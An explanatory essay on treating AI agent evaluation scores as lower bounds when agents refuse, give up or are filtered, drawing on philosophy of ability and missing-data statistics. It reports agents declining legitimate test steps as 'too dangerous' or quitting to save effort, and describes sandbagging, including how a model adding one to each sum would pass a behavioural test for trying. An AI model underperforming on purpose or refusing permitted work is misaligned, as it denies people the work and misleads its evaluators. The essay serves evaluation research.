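# Capability evaluation scores as lower bounds when agents can decline tasks

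## Scores, abilities and declined tasks

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. Testers give the system a set of tasks and report a score, usually the share it solved. People often read this score as a minimum, meaning that the system has shown it can do this much and may be able to do more. That reading works well enough when the system tries every task, but AI agents, which carry out long jobs such as repairing a program or searching the web with little human help, often do not. They refuse some tasks and give up on others, and sometimes a filter that the developer has placed around the model stops the work before it starts. This makes it harder to infer the system's ability from its score.

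### The parts of an agent evaluation

A language model takes in text and produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers wrap it in a scaffold, or harness, which is software that gives the model tools such as a web browser or a command line, keeps a record of what has happened so far, and feeds each result back so that the model can choose its next action. In Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. The same model in a different scaffold is therefore, strictly speaking, a different agent.

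The guide also defines a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, and a trial as one attempt at it. Models do not behave the same way every time, so testers usually run several trials. The transcript is the full record of a trial, including every message and tool call. The grader decides whether the trial succeeded, and it can be code, a second language model with a marking guide, or a person. A good grader does not rely on the agent's own account of its work. A flight-booking agent may say it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

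Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, describe a fairly typical test in which they ran an agent on Cybench, a set of 40 "capture the flag" exercises from professional-level hacking competitions. In each exercise, the solver must get past a security problem to find a hidden string of text, the flag. The agent had a Linux machine, a command line and Python. It could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) on each attempt and submit any number of flags. Ten runs through the 40 exercises gave 400 attempts, and the grader marked each one right or wrong.

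The test conditions include everything the testers fix around the model: the prompt, tools, scaffold, compute budget, scoring and safeguards. Safeguards are the technical measures developers use to keep people from getting harmful information or actions out of a model.

Dubois and colleagues read some of the Cybench transcripts because the results were lower than they had expected. In several of the low-scoring transcripts, the agent had declined to perform key steps, often describing them as "too dangerous", or had stopped making progress halfway through. The grader had marked these attempts wrong because they produced no flag.

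### A pupil who leaves questions blank

School examinations have the same problem in a simpler form. Suppose a pupil answers twelve of twenty questions, leaves the other eight blank and gets nine right. Her score is nine out of twenty, or 45%. Her attempt rate, the share of questions she tried, is 60%. Her attempted-only score, which excludes the blanks, is nine out of twelve, or 75%.

These figures differ from her ability (or capability), which is what she would reliably achieve on questions of this kind, under stated conditions, if she tried. If the nine right answers were not luck and the three wrong ones were her best work, her ability on this paper lies between nine and seventeen out of twenty, depending on how many of the eight blank questions she would have got right. Using the attempted-only score to measure her ability means assuming she would have got six of those eight right, the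 same rate as on the questions she answered, but she may well have chosen the easier ones.

A decline is any case in which a test-taker does not attempt a task, whatever the reason. It is an abstention if she skips the task because she is unsure, lacks information or thinks a guess would do more harm than good. It is a refusal if she skips the task because she objects to doing it. For an AI agent, a refusal is a decline on grounds of rules or values, and it can come from the model itself or from a filter around it.

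Two other kinds of behaviour leave no blanks. A pupil who wants to stay out of the advanced class can write down wrong answers on purpose. In AI systems this is called deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging: the agent attempts the task, or seems to, and does worse than it could. A pupil can also copy from a neighbour, which is equivalent to an invalid success, a task that the grader credits although the agent did not do what the task was meant to test. For instance, the agent may have found the answer on the internet.

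### What can happen to a single task

An agent may solve a task, try and fail, or decline. The developer's filter may also block the request, in which case the model may never get the chance to try. Or the request may pass to a fallback model, usually a weaker one, which answers instead of the tested model, though its answers are still recorded under the tested model's name.

Declines and blocks can be common. The AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* summarises an early case study in which the British government institute ran agents with nine different models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks and examined 6,390 attempts. One agent refused in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered the provider's detector for policy violations in 30%. Several often gave up on hard tasks, and in about 30% of their messages they said they could not solve the task with the information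 they had.

These results can be hard to tell apart. Dubois and colleagues sort attempts into no refusal, partial refusal (the agent balks at first and then makes real progress), indirect refusal (it avoids the task without openly refusing) and critical refusal (it never attempts the task). They use "refusal" broadly, counting agents that abandon a task and declare it unsolvable as indirect refusals. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI bodies, limits "refusals" to cases that arise from safeguards. The narrower use seems better for judging ability. An agent that gives up because it thinks a task is beyond it may be right, and then its failure to finish is some evidence of a limit. It may also have given up to save effort, which Dubois and colleagues suspected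 in some of their transcripts. A policy refusal is much weaker evidence of what the agent could have done.

Agent benchmarks typically report only pass or fail, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. Open refusals and cases where the agent stops engaging without explanation both count as failures, so leaderboard readers can rarely tell them apart from failed attempts. Some testers give more detail. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a comparison of agents for attacking and defending computer systems, counts refused Cybench runs as failures in the main score but reports the refusal rate separately.

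Evaluators can either count answers that needed a fallback model or treat them as failures, and the choice can change a score a lot. For the SRE Bench benchmark, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a score of 22.90% if these answers count and 10.69% if they are treated as failures. A single published score can therefore hide the difference between failed attempts, refusals and blocks by recording them all as zero, and can include successes that belong partly to another model.

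### The score as a floor

A capability score is commonly read as a lower bound, meaning that the agent's true ability is at least as high as the score. Success at a task proves that the agent has the ability, but an agent that fails may still have it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) write in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that once a system has completed a task, "we know for certain the AI system can do at least this much".

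People reason about each other in the same way. Seeing someone swim a length of the pool shows that they can swim, but seeing them stay on the bench doesn't show that they can't. On this reading, declines look harmless because they can only lower the score, so it remains a valid lower bound however many tasks the agent skips. The bound does become less useful, though. If an agent declines every task, its lower bound is zero, which is correct but gives no information about its abilities.

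Testers can try to raise the lower bound through elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance with better prompts, more tools, more compute or further training. In *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, OpenAI explains that it runs capability tests at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities". That setting may well give the highest score the testers can get, but the score is still a lower bound in the logical sense, because an upper bound would have to rule out a higher score, and a better prompt or scaffold might produce one.

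### Who relies on the reading

People who set security requirements use scores as lower bounds most directly. Barnett and Thiergart argue that protective measures must at least guard against whatever a system has already demonstrated, and should go further, though nobody can be certain how much further. If an agent has broken into a test server, the argument for protecting real servers does not depend on how many other tasks the agent declined.

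Several AI developers publish safety frameworks that name in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, such as significantly helping people with only basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Developers then use tests to help decide whether a new model has reached one of these thresholds. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company treats all three models in the family as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and that none reaches that level in AI self-improvement. Anthropic treated its model Mythos 5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons. It judged that the model fell short of the threshold for novel ones, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

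A lower-bound score can support the claim that a model has reached a capability threshold, but not the claim that it hasn't, because the second claim rests on the model's failures, and these may include tasks it declined. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the large AI companies, lists as good practice checking whether low scores come from limited ability or from refusals and sandbagging. Some companies also keep "low-refusal" versions of their models only for testing, since safety training can mask abilities that an outsider could reach with modest effort.

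Buyers are a third audience. Regulators and developers ask whether a system is safe to release, while a company considering adopting it asks whether it can automate particular tasks. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025) points out that both groups use the term "capability evaluations". For the buyer, a refusal is a real loss because the work does not get done. Buyers also compare products, and lower bounds are poorly suited to comparison. Suppose a second pupil answers all twenty questions and gets eleven right. She scores 55% and ranks above the first pupil, who scored 45%. But the first pupil left eight questions blank and may be able to answer anywhere from nine to seventeen correctly, so the ranking does not show which pupil is more able. Rankings of AI agents with different refusal rates have the same weakness.

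### What the reading leaves open

Calling a score a lower bound doesn't specify what it is a lower bound on. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026), which compares methods for testing how well models persuade, counts each refused attempt as zero and warns that a model can therefore rank lower because it declined, even if it is no less persuasive when it tries. Scoring refusals as zero describes the model as deployed, while excluding them describes it when it is willing to do the task. Either can be the right thing to measure, but a lower bound on one may not be a lower bound on the other.

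A score might be a lower bound for the bare model, for the model in one particular scaffold, or for the product that customers use, with its filters and fallbacks. Refusal rates can differ widely between systems that use the same model. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* compared two harnesses on a biology benchmark, and the model refused 49.3% of the time in one and 16.8% in the other.

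Every score reflects particular test conditions, which readers often cannot reconstruct. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to record whether safeguards were on or off, to justify the choice, and to report any attempts to get around them. But in 2026 *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the American standards agency NIST, still described consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". Without such a record, a reader who sees 45% on a leaderboard has a lower bound, but may not know which ability or system it applies to, or whether the test conditions resemble the ones the reader cares about.

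## What it means to be able to do something and not do it

If ability is what someone would reliably achieve if she tried, then a pupil's blank answers don't count against her, because she didn't try to answer those questions. That conclusion depends largely on the definition, and there are others. Philosophers have argued over definitions of this form since David Hume, and some of the difficult cases for them look a lot like AI models that refuse tasks.

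### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, how the speaker uses it on a given occasion. A tired speaker makes grammatical mistakes but still knows the grammar. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) apply the distinction to AI. Their running example is Kevin, who can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. If Kevin is distracted or the room is badly lit, he will get some vases wrong, but he still has the skill.

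Language models vary in much the same way. A few solved examples in the prompt, or an instruction to reason step by step, raise scores on many tasks. "Jailbreak" prompts, which users write to get around safety training, get answers from models that would otherwise refuse. Harding and Sharadin argue that such prompts change how a capability is brought out but leave the capability itself unchanged. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) follows them in holding that a model that fails a task may still have the competence to do it.

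The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related distinction between general and specific ability. A trained tennis player at the service line with a racket and ball has the specific ability to serve, because nothing prevents her from serving. Without a racket, she has only the general ability. The philosopher Kadri Vihvelin also distinguishes narrow abilities, which depend only on a person's internal constitution, from wide abilities, which also depend on the surroundings. Two copies of the same model, only one of which is behind a filter, have the same narrow abilities but different wide ones.

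Test theory has a formula for the gap between competence and performance. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that AI evaluations need an explicit theory of capability, describes cognitive diagnostic models, which treat ability as a list of skills that a test-taker has or lacks. The question 3 + 4 − 1, for example, requires addition and subtraction. Someone with the required skills answers correctly with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the chance of a slip, and someone without them answers correctly with probability *g*, the chance of a lucky guess.

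A skilled agent's refusal would have to count as a slip, but it fits that role poorly. Each question has its own *s*, the same for every test-taker, which suits carelessness better than a policy that only some agents have. Suppose *s* is 0.1 for every question and an agent with all the skills declines half of them. It will get 45% of all the questions right where the formula predicts 90%, and anyone fitting the formula to its answers may well conclude that it lacks some of the skills. *Position* warns that such theories describe human behaviour and need adapting for AI.

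### Succeeding if one tried

On the simple conditional analysis, a person can do X if and only if she would do X if she tried. Hume gave a version of it, and G. E. Moore revived it in 1912. Mandelkern points out in *Week 3* (2024), a set of seminar notes on ability, that "I can swim across this pool" and "If I try to swim across this pool, I'll succeed" feel like the same claim. The analysis also explains why sitting on the bench isn't evidence that someone can't swim.

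The philosopher J. L. Austin raised the case of a good golfer who tries an easy putt and misses. It is false that he would have holed it if he had tried, since he did try, yet most people would still say that he was able to hole it. A defender of the analysis can reply that it covers only specific ability. On this view, the golfer wasn't in a position to hole the putt on that occasion, though he keeps the general ability to hole putts like it.

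On Romy Jaster's "success view," someone is able to do something if she succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to do it, so a single failure, such as a missed putt, matters very little. This view also suits AI testing, because testers can estimate the proportion by running repeated trials.

Keith Lehrer's 1968 example is harder to deal with. He imagined being offered a bowl of candy that contains small red sugar balls, for which he has a pathological aversion, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. If he chose to take one, he would take one, since there is nothing wrong with his hand. But he can't bring himself to choose it, so he is "utterly unable to touch one" even though the conditional is true.

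One response is to doubt the conditional. Someone with a phobia might well fail if he tried to take a red candy, and Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, are themselves not fully convinced that he would succeed. Another response is to limit the analysis to non-psychological ability, but the ordinary notion of ability seems to include psychological requirements too. Some philosophers instead hold that a person has an ability if she is disposed to succeed when she tries, much as a glass is disposed to break when struck even if packing material keeps it whole. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, argue that this dispositional view inherits some of the conditional analysis's problems.

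Mandelkern and colleagues propose a fix that changes what the person has to try. On their account, someone can do X if there is some "practically available" action such that, if she tried it, she would do X. Suppose the golfer aimed to the left of a tree and a freak gust blew his ball off course. He was able to make the shot because he could have aimed to the right, and would then have made it. The man with the phobia is unable to take a candy because taking one isn't practically available to him.

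The options available to a person depend partly on what that person knows. In another of their examples, Lizzie faces a hundred buttons and doesn't know which one wins a prize. She can press any button, including the winning one, but it would be odd to say without qualification that she is able to win the prize. An AI agent with a command line is in a similar position. It can type any command, and some sequence of commands would break into the server, but that alone doesn't make it able to break in.

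The repair's weak point is the idea of availability. Mandelkern and colleagues don't fully explain why taking a red candy is available to most people but not to Lehrer's character. If it is available to most people because they are able to try, the account is circular. It may still correctly describe how people use the word "can", which was its main purpose.

### Succeeding in some conditions

The main rival is called the orthodox account. In its original version, a person can do X if her doing X is compatible with certain facts about her and her circumstances. This condition is very easy to satisfy. Mandelkern and colleagues describe Susie, a small child who has never got a dart to stick in the board. Hitting a bullseye on her next throw is compatible with everything about her, but that hardly makes her able to hit one.

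Harding and Sharadin discuss a stronger version, on which a model can do X if it reliably does X under some set of background conditions. They suspect that most AI researchers have this version in mind. It fits the practice of searching for a prompt that works, and it doesn't require a definition of "trying" for a machine. It also accounts for many refusals, since a model that refuses a task can still do it, on this version, if some other prompt gets the model to do it reliably.

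"Some set of background conditions" is too broad, because a prompting strategy can be any rule for turning a test question into an input for the model. Suppose the test is adding two numbers. An ordinary strategy produces the input "What is 23 + 34?" Another strategy computes the sum first, then puts an instruction before the question telling the model to output 57 whatever it is asked. With the second strategy, a model could get every sum right by copying the answer from the prompt, and the orthodox account would imply that it can add.

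A defender can rule out prompts that contain the answer, but must then also deal with hints and partial solutions. The reason for ruling those out is presumably that a model using them isn't really adding, and that reason again relies on something like the idea of trying.

*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines capability by the test itself, as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol. This is part of an approach that avoids inferring hidden intentions in software. The definition lets anyone check a claim about capability, but it removes the distinction between competence and performance. A model that refuses a task under the protocol counts as unable to do it, then counts as able once testers reword the prompt and it complies.

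The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines capabilities more loosely, as the range of tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them, without considering whether the system tries. But it warns that evaluation results depend heavily on how testers choose and phrase their examples, which makes it especially hard to show that a capability is absent.

### Harding and Sharadin's definition

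Harding and Sharadin begin with three requirements for any account of what models can do. The first is reliability. Someone who judges one vase correctly may have been lucky. Harding and Sharadin also imagine a program, UNIFORM, that ignores its input and picks every token at random. UNIFORM has a tiny chance of matching any answer from a good language model word for word, but almost no claims about UNIFORM's abilities are true. More reliable success is therefore better evidence of ability. How much reliability is enough depends on the task, and for harmful outputs such as hate speech, people may worry if a model produces them in even one situation.

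The second requirement is that the account should separate competence from performance, so that an ability can stay the same while methods of bringing it out change. The third is non-coincidence, meaning that accidental successes shouldn't count. If the forgeries in a collection happen to be the worn vases, Kevin could score well by calling the worn vases forgeries, without being able to detect a forgery. The same would be true if he had memorised the labels.

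BERT, an early language model, scored highly on tests of whether one statement follows from others. Much of its success came from crude rules, such as accepting a conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When researchers wrote examples on which these rules gave wrong answers, BERT's performance fell.

The definition keeps the "some conditions" of the orthodox account and adds a conditional inside it. A model can do X if and only if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X across the range of test questions whenever its output is best explained as being directed at X. Harding and Sharadin call this last condition "trying". They also assume that someone has already defined X by choosing the kind of question and the standard of success.

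It may seem odd to describe software as "trying". According to Mandelkern's notes, it sounds wrong to say that a lift is trying to carry 1,500 pounds, even though it can. Harding and Sharadin reply that the word itself doesn't matter. The important question is which explanation best predicts how the output would have differed if the input had been different, and testers can check this without taking a view on whether models have intentions.

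#### The test for trying

A proposed behavioural test requires the output to change when testers alter the input in a way that matters to the task, and to stay the same when the alteration doesn't matter.

Suppose a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, and should stay at 57 when the wording becomes "the sum of 23 and 34". A model told to output 57 whatever the question fails the first condition. A model asked for a random number between 50 and 60 that happens to produce 57 will probably fail the second, because a harmless rewording may well lead to a different number. Neither condition requires a correct answer, so a model can try and fail. A stock refusal doesn't count as trying, because it stays the same when the numbers in the question change.

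The test has limits, several of which Harding and Sharadin point out. For skills such as translation, almost any change to the input matters, so testers have little they can use to check the second condition. Behaviour also can't fully settle which explanation is best, so testers may need to look inside the model. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* describes a similar approach, in which researchers intervene on a model's internal representations of linguistic properties to study its competence at particular tasks.

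The test can also mislead when a model deliberately underperforms. A model could add correctly and then report the sum plus one. Asked for 23 + 34, it would answer 58. It would answer 59 if 23 became 24, and still 58 if the question were reworded. It therefore meets both conditions and counts as trying to add, yet every answer is wrong, so testers who relied on the test alone would conclude that it can't add. The full definition handles this case better because "giving the sum plus one" predicts the outputs better than "adding" does, but somebody has to think of that explanation first.

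It is also unclear how to apply the test to agents on long tasks. In a hacking exercise, testers could move the security flaw, which should change what the agent does, or rename the server, which shouldn't. But two transcripts of the same long task will rarely match even when nothing has changed, so "the same output" would have to mean something looser, such as the same line of attack. Harding and Sharadin leave to future work the question of which test is right for systems built out of language models. Partial refusals are also hard to classify, because the test counts each whole output as either trying or not trying.

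#### The protocol

The definition leads to a procedure for evaluating a model:

1. Decide how to test X, and produce many questions.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, such as different prompts.
3. Run every question under each set.
4. Apply a test for trying, chosen in advance, and throw away the outputs on which the model wasn't trying.
5. If the model reliably succeeds on the remaining outputs under at least one set of conditions, conclude that it can do X. If there is no such set, conclude that it can't.

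Suppose a test has 100 questions. With a plain prompt, a model refuses 60, tries 40 and solves 34. Its ordinary score is 34%, but it succeeds on 85% of its tries. With a second prompt, it refuses 10, tries 90 and solves 72, which is 80% of its tries. The second success rate is a little lower but is much better evidence of what the model can do, because it covers 90 of the 100 questions.

Harding and Sharadin make the same point in general terms. They say that judging a model's reliability depends on how many outputs testers have thrown away, and they urge caution about claiming an ability when the model tries only a very narrow range of questions. An agent that tries five questions out of 100 and solves all five may have picked the easy ones. The pupil's attempted-only score has the same weakness. For such cases, Harding and Sharadin suggest success criteria that apply to the model's internal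 states. Testers could also claim only that the agent can do tasks like those five.

### Four ways of not doing it

Four systems might return no working attack code when asked, each for a different reason. The first refuses as a matter of policy, the second has been trained never to try, the third writes the code but a filter blocks it, and the fourth never learned how to write it.

The first system can write attack code on all three accounts, as long as it would succeed if it tried and some prompt reliably gets it to comply. Harding and Sharadin think this is the usual situation after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of safety training that adjusts a model using people's preferences between outputs. They argue that this training mostly changes how often a model tries to do harmful things, not whether it succeeds when it tries. They point out that the method makes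 few changes to the model compared with earlier training, and that its algorithms penalise large departures from the original model. Further training also easily undoes its effects, and the right prompts get around them.

The wording of a refusal doesn't help much in telling whether the speaker is unable or unwilling. Mandelkern and colleagues describe a man who turns down a dinner invitation by saying that he isn't able to come because he is going to a film. He would get to the dinner if he tried, but he means that he has other plans. His friend can fairly answer that of course he is able to come. When a model replies "I can't help with that", it could likewise be unable to help or declining to.

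The second system resembles Lehrer's candy case. If no prompt gets the model to try, then there are no conditions in which it reliably writes attack code, so on the orthodox account it is unable to. But it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried, in which case it is able to on both the simple conditional analysis and Harding and Sharadin's definition. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that this is a problem, since it seems natural to say that such thorough training has removed the ability. They are not sure that the conditional has a definite truth value here, because their notion of "trying" is so minimal.

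They can borrow the idea of a practically available action. They suggest that an action is available to a text-producing model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that carries it out. This makes ability a matter of degree, which seems right for real models, since safety training may make an output very unlikely without making it impossible. The protocol doesn't help with a model that never tries, because testers would discard every output and have nothing left to judge.

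Calling the second system unable could also be misleading in practice if a little more training would make it produce the attack code again. Harding and Sharadin treat a model before and after such training as two different models, but they add that if very little training is enough, that is indirect evidence that the earlier model already had the ability.

For the third system, the answer depends on which ability is meant. Harding and Sharadin say that a model behind a perfect filter keeps its general ability to do a task but lacks the deployment-specific ability to do it where people use the model. They compare it to a vase in thick bubble wrap. A person still has the general ability to break the vase, but she can't break it while it is wrapped. Philosophers call such an ability masked.

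Randolph Clarke has objected to this kind of answer in the human case. Clarke argues that if something would stop a person whenever she tried, and its being there isn't up to her, then in an ordinary sense she is unable to do it. The natural reply is that Clarke is talking about specific ability, meaning what she can do in her actual circumstances. A company that wants to know what customers can get out of its product needs to know the model's specific ability in that deployment, while someone worried about thieves copying the model and running it without the filter needs to know its general ability.

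To test for a deployment-specific ability, evaluators should use the questions that will come up in that setting and vary only what users can change, which is often just the prompt. An agent can do better on this test than on a test of general ability. For example, if an auctioneer shows Kevin only vases he has seen before, Kevin can do that job well even if he can't detect forgeries elsewhere.

The fourth system is unable on every account, but the evidence may not look very different. If it writes code aimed at the flaw and the code fails, the output counts as an attempt and as evidence that it can't do the task. If it knows so little that it produces irrelevant text, the text won't change when relevant parts of the task do, and testers following the protocol will discard it. Testers can then end up with no counted attempts from either an ignorant model or one that always refuses. Discarding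 non-attempts keeps testers from mistaking refusal for inability, but it also leaves some real inability out of the results. To tell the two apart, testers need experiments that give a model a reason to try or train it to try.

### Where the model ends

Whether a refusal belongs to the agent or to its surroundings depends on where one draws the line between them. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with the function that training produces, which takes a list of tokens and scores each possible next token. They count everything else as background conditions, including the software that cuts text into tokens, the rule for choosing a token from the scores, any hidden instructions and any filters. On this view, a refusal belongs to the model if it comes from the trained parameters, and to the surroundings if it comes from a filter or appears only because of a hidden instruction.

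They regard the line between a model and its scaffold as largely a convention, and they suggest drawing it by a principle they call the fixed point perspective. If a feature of the scaffold stays the same in every evaluation of the model, it makes sense to treat it as part of the model. When the scaffold becomes especially complex, they would count the model and scaffold together as a new model. That fits the practice of treating an agent as a model and its harness together.

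Whether a filter counts as part of the system being tested can therefore depend on who is testing it. The developer can run the model with or without the filter, so for the developer the filter is part of the surroundings. An outside tester who can reach the model only through the company's app cannot remove the filter, and so in effect tests the model and the filter as one system.

The developer and the outside tester can both be right without the system's abilities depending on who is testing it. They are making claims about two different systems, one without a filter and one with it, and confusion starts when they use the same name for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a complaint about theories on which the truth of "she can do it" varies with the speaker's context, since a person's abilities presumably don't depend on what other people are interested in. A similar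 complaint doesn't apply here, because neither system has to change when the tester does.

A refusal can also come from the model itself without being an inability. Lehrer's aversion is part of him, and it leaves him unable to take the candy. A pupil's objection to a question is part of her too, but she could answer if she changed her mind. They differ in whether anything would bring them to try. Nobody can remove Lehrer's aversion before he is offered the next bowl of candy, but testers with enough access to a model can change its instructions or train it further, which removes many trained refusals.

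## The lower-bound inference, premise by premise

If we define an agent's ability as what it would achieve if it tried, a short proof shows that its score is a lower bound on that ability. The proof also gives an upper bound, which shows how far the ability could be above the score. But some of the proof's premises fail in ordinary agent tests.

### The proof

For each task in a test, let *A* be 1 if the agent attempts the task and 0 if it declines. Let *Y* be 1 if the agent would solve the task on attempting it, and 0 if it wouldn't. *Y* has a value even for a declined task, although nobody gets to see it. A task earns credit only when the agent attempts it and succeeds, which is when *A* × *Y* equals 1. So:

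- score = mean of *A* × *Y*
- ability = mean of *Y*
- ability − score = mean of (1 − *A*) × *Y*

The difference between ability and score is the share of tasks that the agent declined but would have solved. That share can't be less than zero, and it can't be more than the share the agent declined. Therefore:

score ≤ ability ≤ score + share declined

When an agent's results vary from run to run, *Y* can stand for its probability of success, and the inequality holds for average scores over many runs.

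Suppose an agent is given 100 tasks. It solves 40, fails 25, and declines 35. Its score is 40%, and its attempted-only score is 40 out of 65, or 61.5%. Its ability is 40% if it would have failed every task it declined, and 75% if it would have solved them all. Every whole percentage in between is also possible, so the range can't be narrowed from these figures alone.

Economists call this result Manski's worst-case bounds for missing data, and Manski (2003) states it for averages and probabilities in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*. The range is as wide as the share of missing outcomes, here 35 percentage points. A larger test doesn't narrow it, as Manski (2026) explains in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, because some of the new outcomes will be missing too. If the agent were given 10,000 tasks, passed 4,000 and declined 3,500, the bounds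 would still be 40% and 75%.

In 1954, Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested a similarly cautious treatment of surveys with missing answers, but Cochran later decided that the resulting error figures were too large to be useful. His complaint is fair, but it doesn't make a narrower range correct, because any narrower range depends on an assumption about the missing answers.

The lower bound of 40% is more reliable than the upper bound of 75%, which holds only if the agent can't do any of the 25 tasks it failed. If it failed five of them on purpose, its ability could be as high as 80%. The lower bound would still hold, because it depends only on the successes.

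### Why the attempted-only score is neither a floor nor a ceiling

Let *q* be the share of the declined tasks that the agent would have solved. In the example, its ability is 40% + 0.35 × *q*. This equals the attempted-only score of 61.5% only when *q* is also 61.5%. The agent's ability is 47% if *q* is 20% and 68% if *q* is 80%.

Anyone who uses the attempted-only score to estimate ability is therefore assuming that declines have nothing to do with difficulty. Statisticians describe such data as "missing at random". Manski thinks the assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. In *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023) study classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) that can decline to answer. They likewise call it unrealistic to suppose that the unanswered inputs are a random subset.

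An attempted-only score can be too high or too low, depending on why the agent declines tasks. If the agent skips tasks it finds hard, the score will be above its ability. If it refuses anything that mentions malware, it may skip some very easy tasks, and then the score can be too low.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) reports a real case with proportions close to those of the example. The researchers trained several versions of a small language model on hard mathematics problems. Each version received one point for a right answer and none for "I don't know", but the penalty for a wrong answer varied. The version with no penalty answered almost everything and got 88.5% right. The version with a ten-point penalty declined 34.4% of the time and got 62.9% right overall, for an attempted-only score of 95.8%.

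The always-answering version is a reasonable stand-in for how the cautious one would do if it had to answer, though the two were trained separately, so the match is imperfect. On that basis, the cautious version's ability is about 88.5%, well above its score and well below its attempted-only score. Mohamadi and colleagues also found that the always-answering version solved 75.2% of the problems the cautious one usually declined, so those problems were harder than average but mostly solvable.

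The gap was much larger in a similar experiment with medical exam questions. A version trained with a five-point penalty answered only 7.25% of the questions and got 87.0% of those right, while the version that always answered got 50.1% right.

### The premises

To take 40% as a lower bound on what the agent can do, a reader needs five premises:

1. A declined task earns nothing.
2. Every credited success is real.
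3. The claim about ability concerns the same tasks and test conditions as the score.
4. Attempting one task doesn't change the agent's chances on another.
5. If the claim extends to a wider family of tasks, the tested ones represent that family.

Some scoring rules reward declines. *On the Treatment of Missing Item Responses in Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data* (Robitzsch, 2021) describes one that gives a skipped multiple-choice question the credit a random guess would earn on average. With four options per question, 35 declines would earn 8.75 points and raise the example score to 48.75%, although the agent might be able to solve only 40 of the tasks. Agent tests can also give full credit for inaction when that is the right response.

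A correct answer doesn't always show that the agent can do the task. If the agent got 40 of 100 tasks right but copied five of those answers from a website, only 35 successes count as evidence, and the lower bound drops to 35%. Lucky guesses also inflate the score. On 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each, an agent that guesses at random will get about 25 right, even though it can't reliably answer any of them.

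A score may also stop being a lower bound when the test conditions change. An agent that solves 40% of tasks with internet access may solve only 25% without it, so 40% is not a lower bound for the offline agent. Changing the scaffold can have the same effect. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva et al., 2026) applies item response theory, a method from educational testing, to coding agents. It assigns an ability to each language model and each scaffold, adds the two, subtracts the task's difficulty, and converts the result into a probability of success. If the result is zero, the agent has a 50% chance of success, and moving the model to a scaffold one unit weaker would cut that to about 27% on the same task.

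The original score is still a lower bound on what the model can do in the scaffold the testers used. It therefore supports the claim that the model can do this much under some conditions, which may be all that someone worried about misuse needs to know.

### Tasks that share a budget

Suppose an agent has ten hours for ten tasks. Six of them take it 1.5 hours each, and it cannot do the other four. If it recognises those four and skips them, it finishes the other six in nine hours and scores 60%. If it attempts all ten and spends an hour on each, it finishes none of them. The 60% is not a lower bound on what the agent would score if it attempted everything, because that score could be zero.

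The proof fails when tasks share a budget, because it assumes that each task has a single value of *Y*, whatever the agent does on the others. Statisticians call this assumption non-interference. With a shared budget, whether the agent would solve a task depends on how many others it attempts. Choe and colleagues can assume non-interference because a classifier that labels one picture uses up nothing it needs for the next. But an agent working through a list of tasks in one session may be sharing time, money and memory between them.

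Two narrower claims still hold. The agent can solve at least six of the ten tasks if it has 1.5 hours for each, and it can score at least 60% if it has ten hours for the whole set and can choose which tasks to attempt. The second claim includes choosing tasks well as part of the ability, which makes sense for a buyer who wants as much work as possible done in a day, but less sense for someone who wants to know whether the agent can do one dangerous task when it has all the time it needs.

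A shared budget can also make the ceiling too low. Suppose the agent spends eight hours on the four tasks it cannot solve, solves one of the others in the next 1.5 hours, and barely starts the remaining five before time runs out. It has declined nothing, so the formula gives an ability of exactly 10%, even though the agent could have solved six of the ten tasks. Giving each task its own budget avoids this problem. Dubois and colleagues did this in their Cybench test, allowing 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

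### From the tested tasks to the rest

People rarely care about 100 particular tasks. They want to know about a family, such as repairing bugs in Python programs, and a sample can be lucky. If testers draw 100 tasks at random from a large family and the agent solves 40, an approximate one-sided 95% lower bound is:

0.40 − 1.645 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 100) ≈ 0.32

A tester who follows this procedure repeatedly will set the bound too high about 5% of the time. So the floor for the family is about 32%, not 40%.

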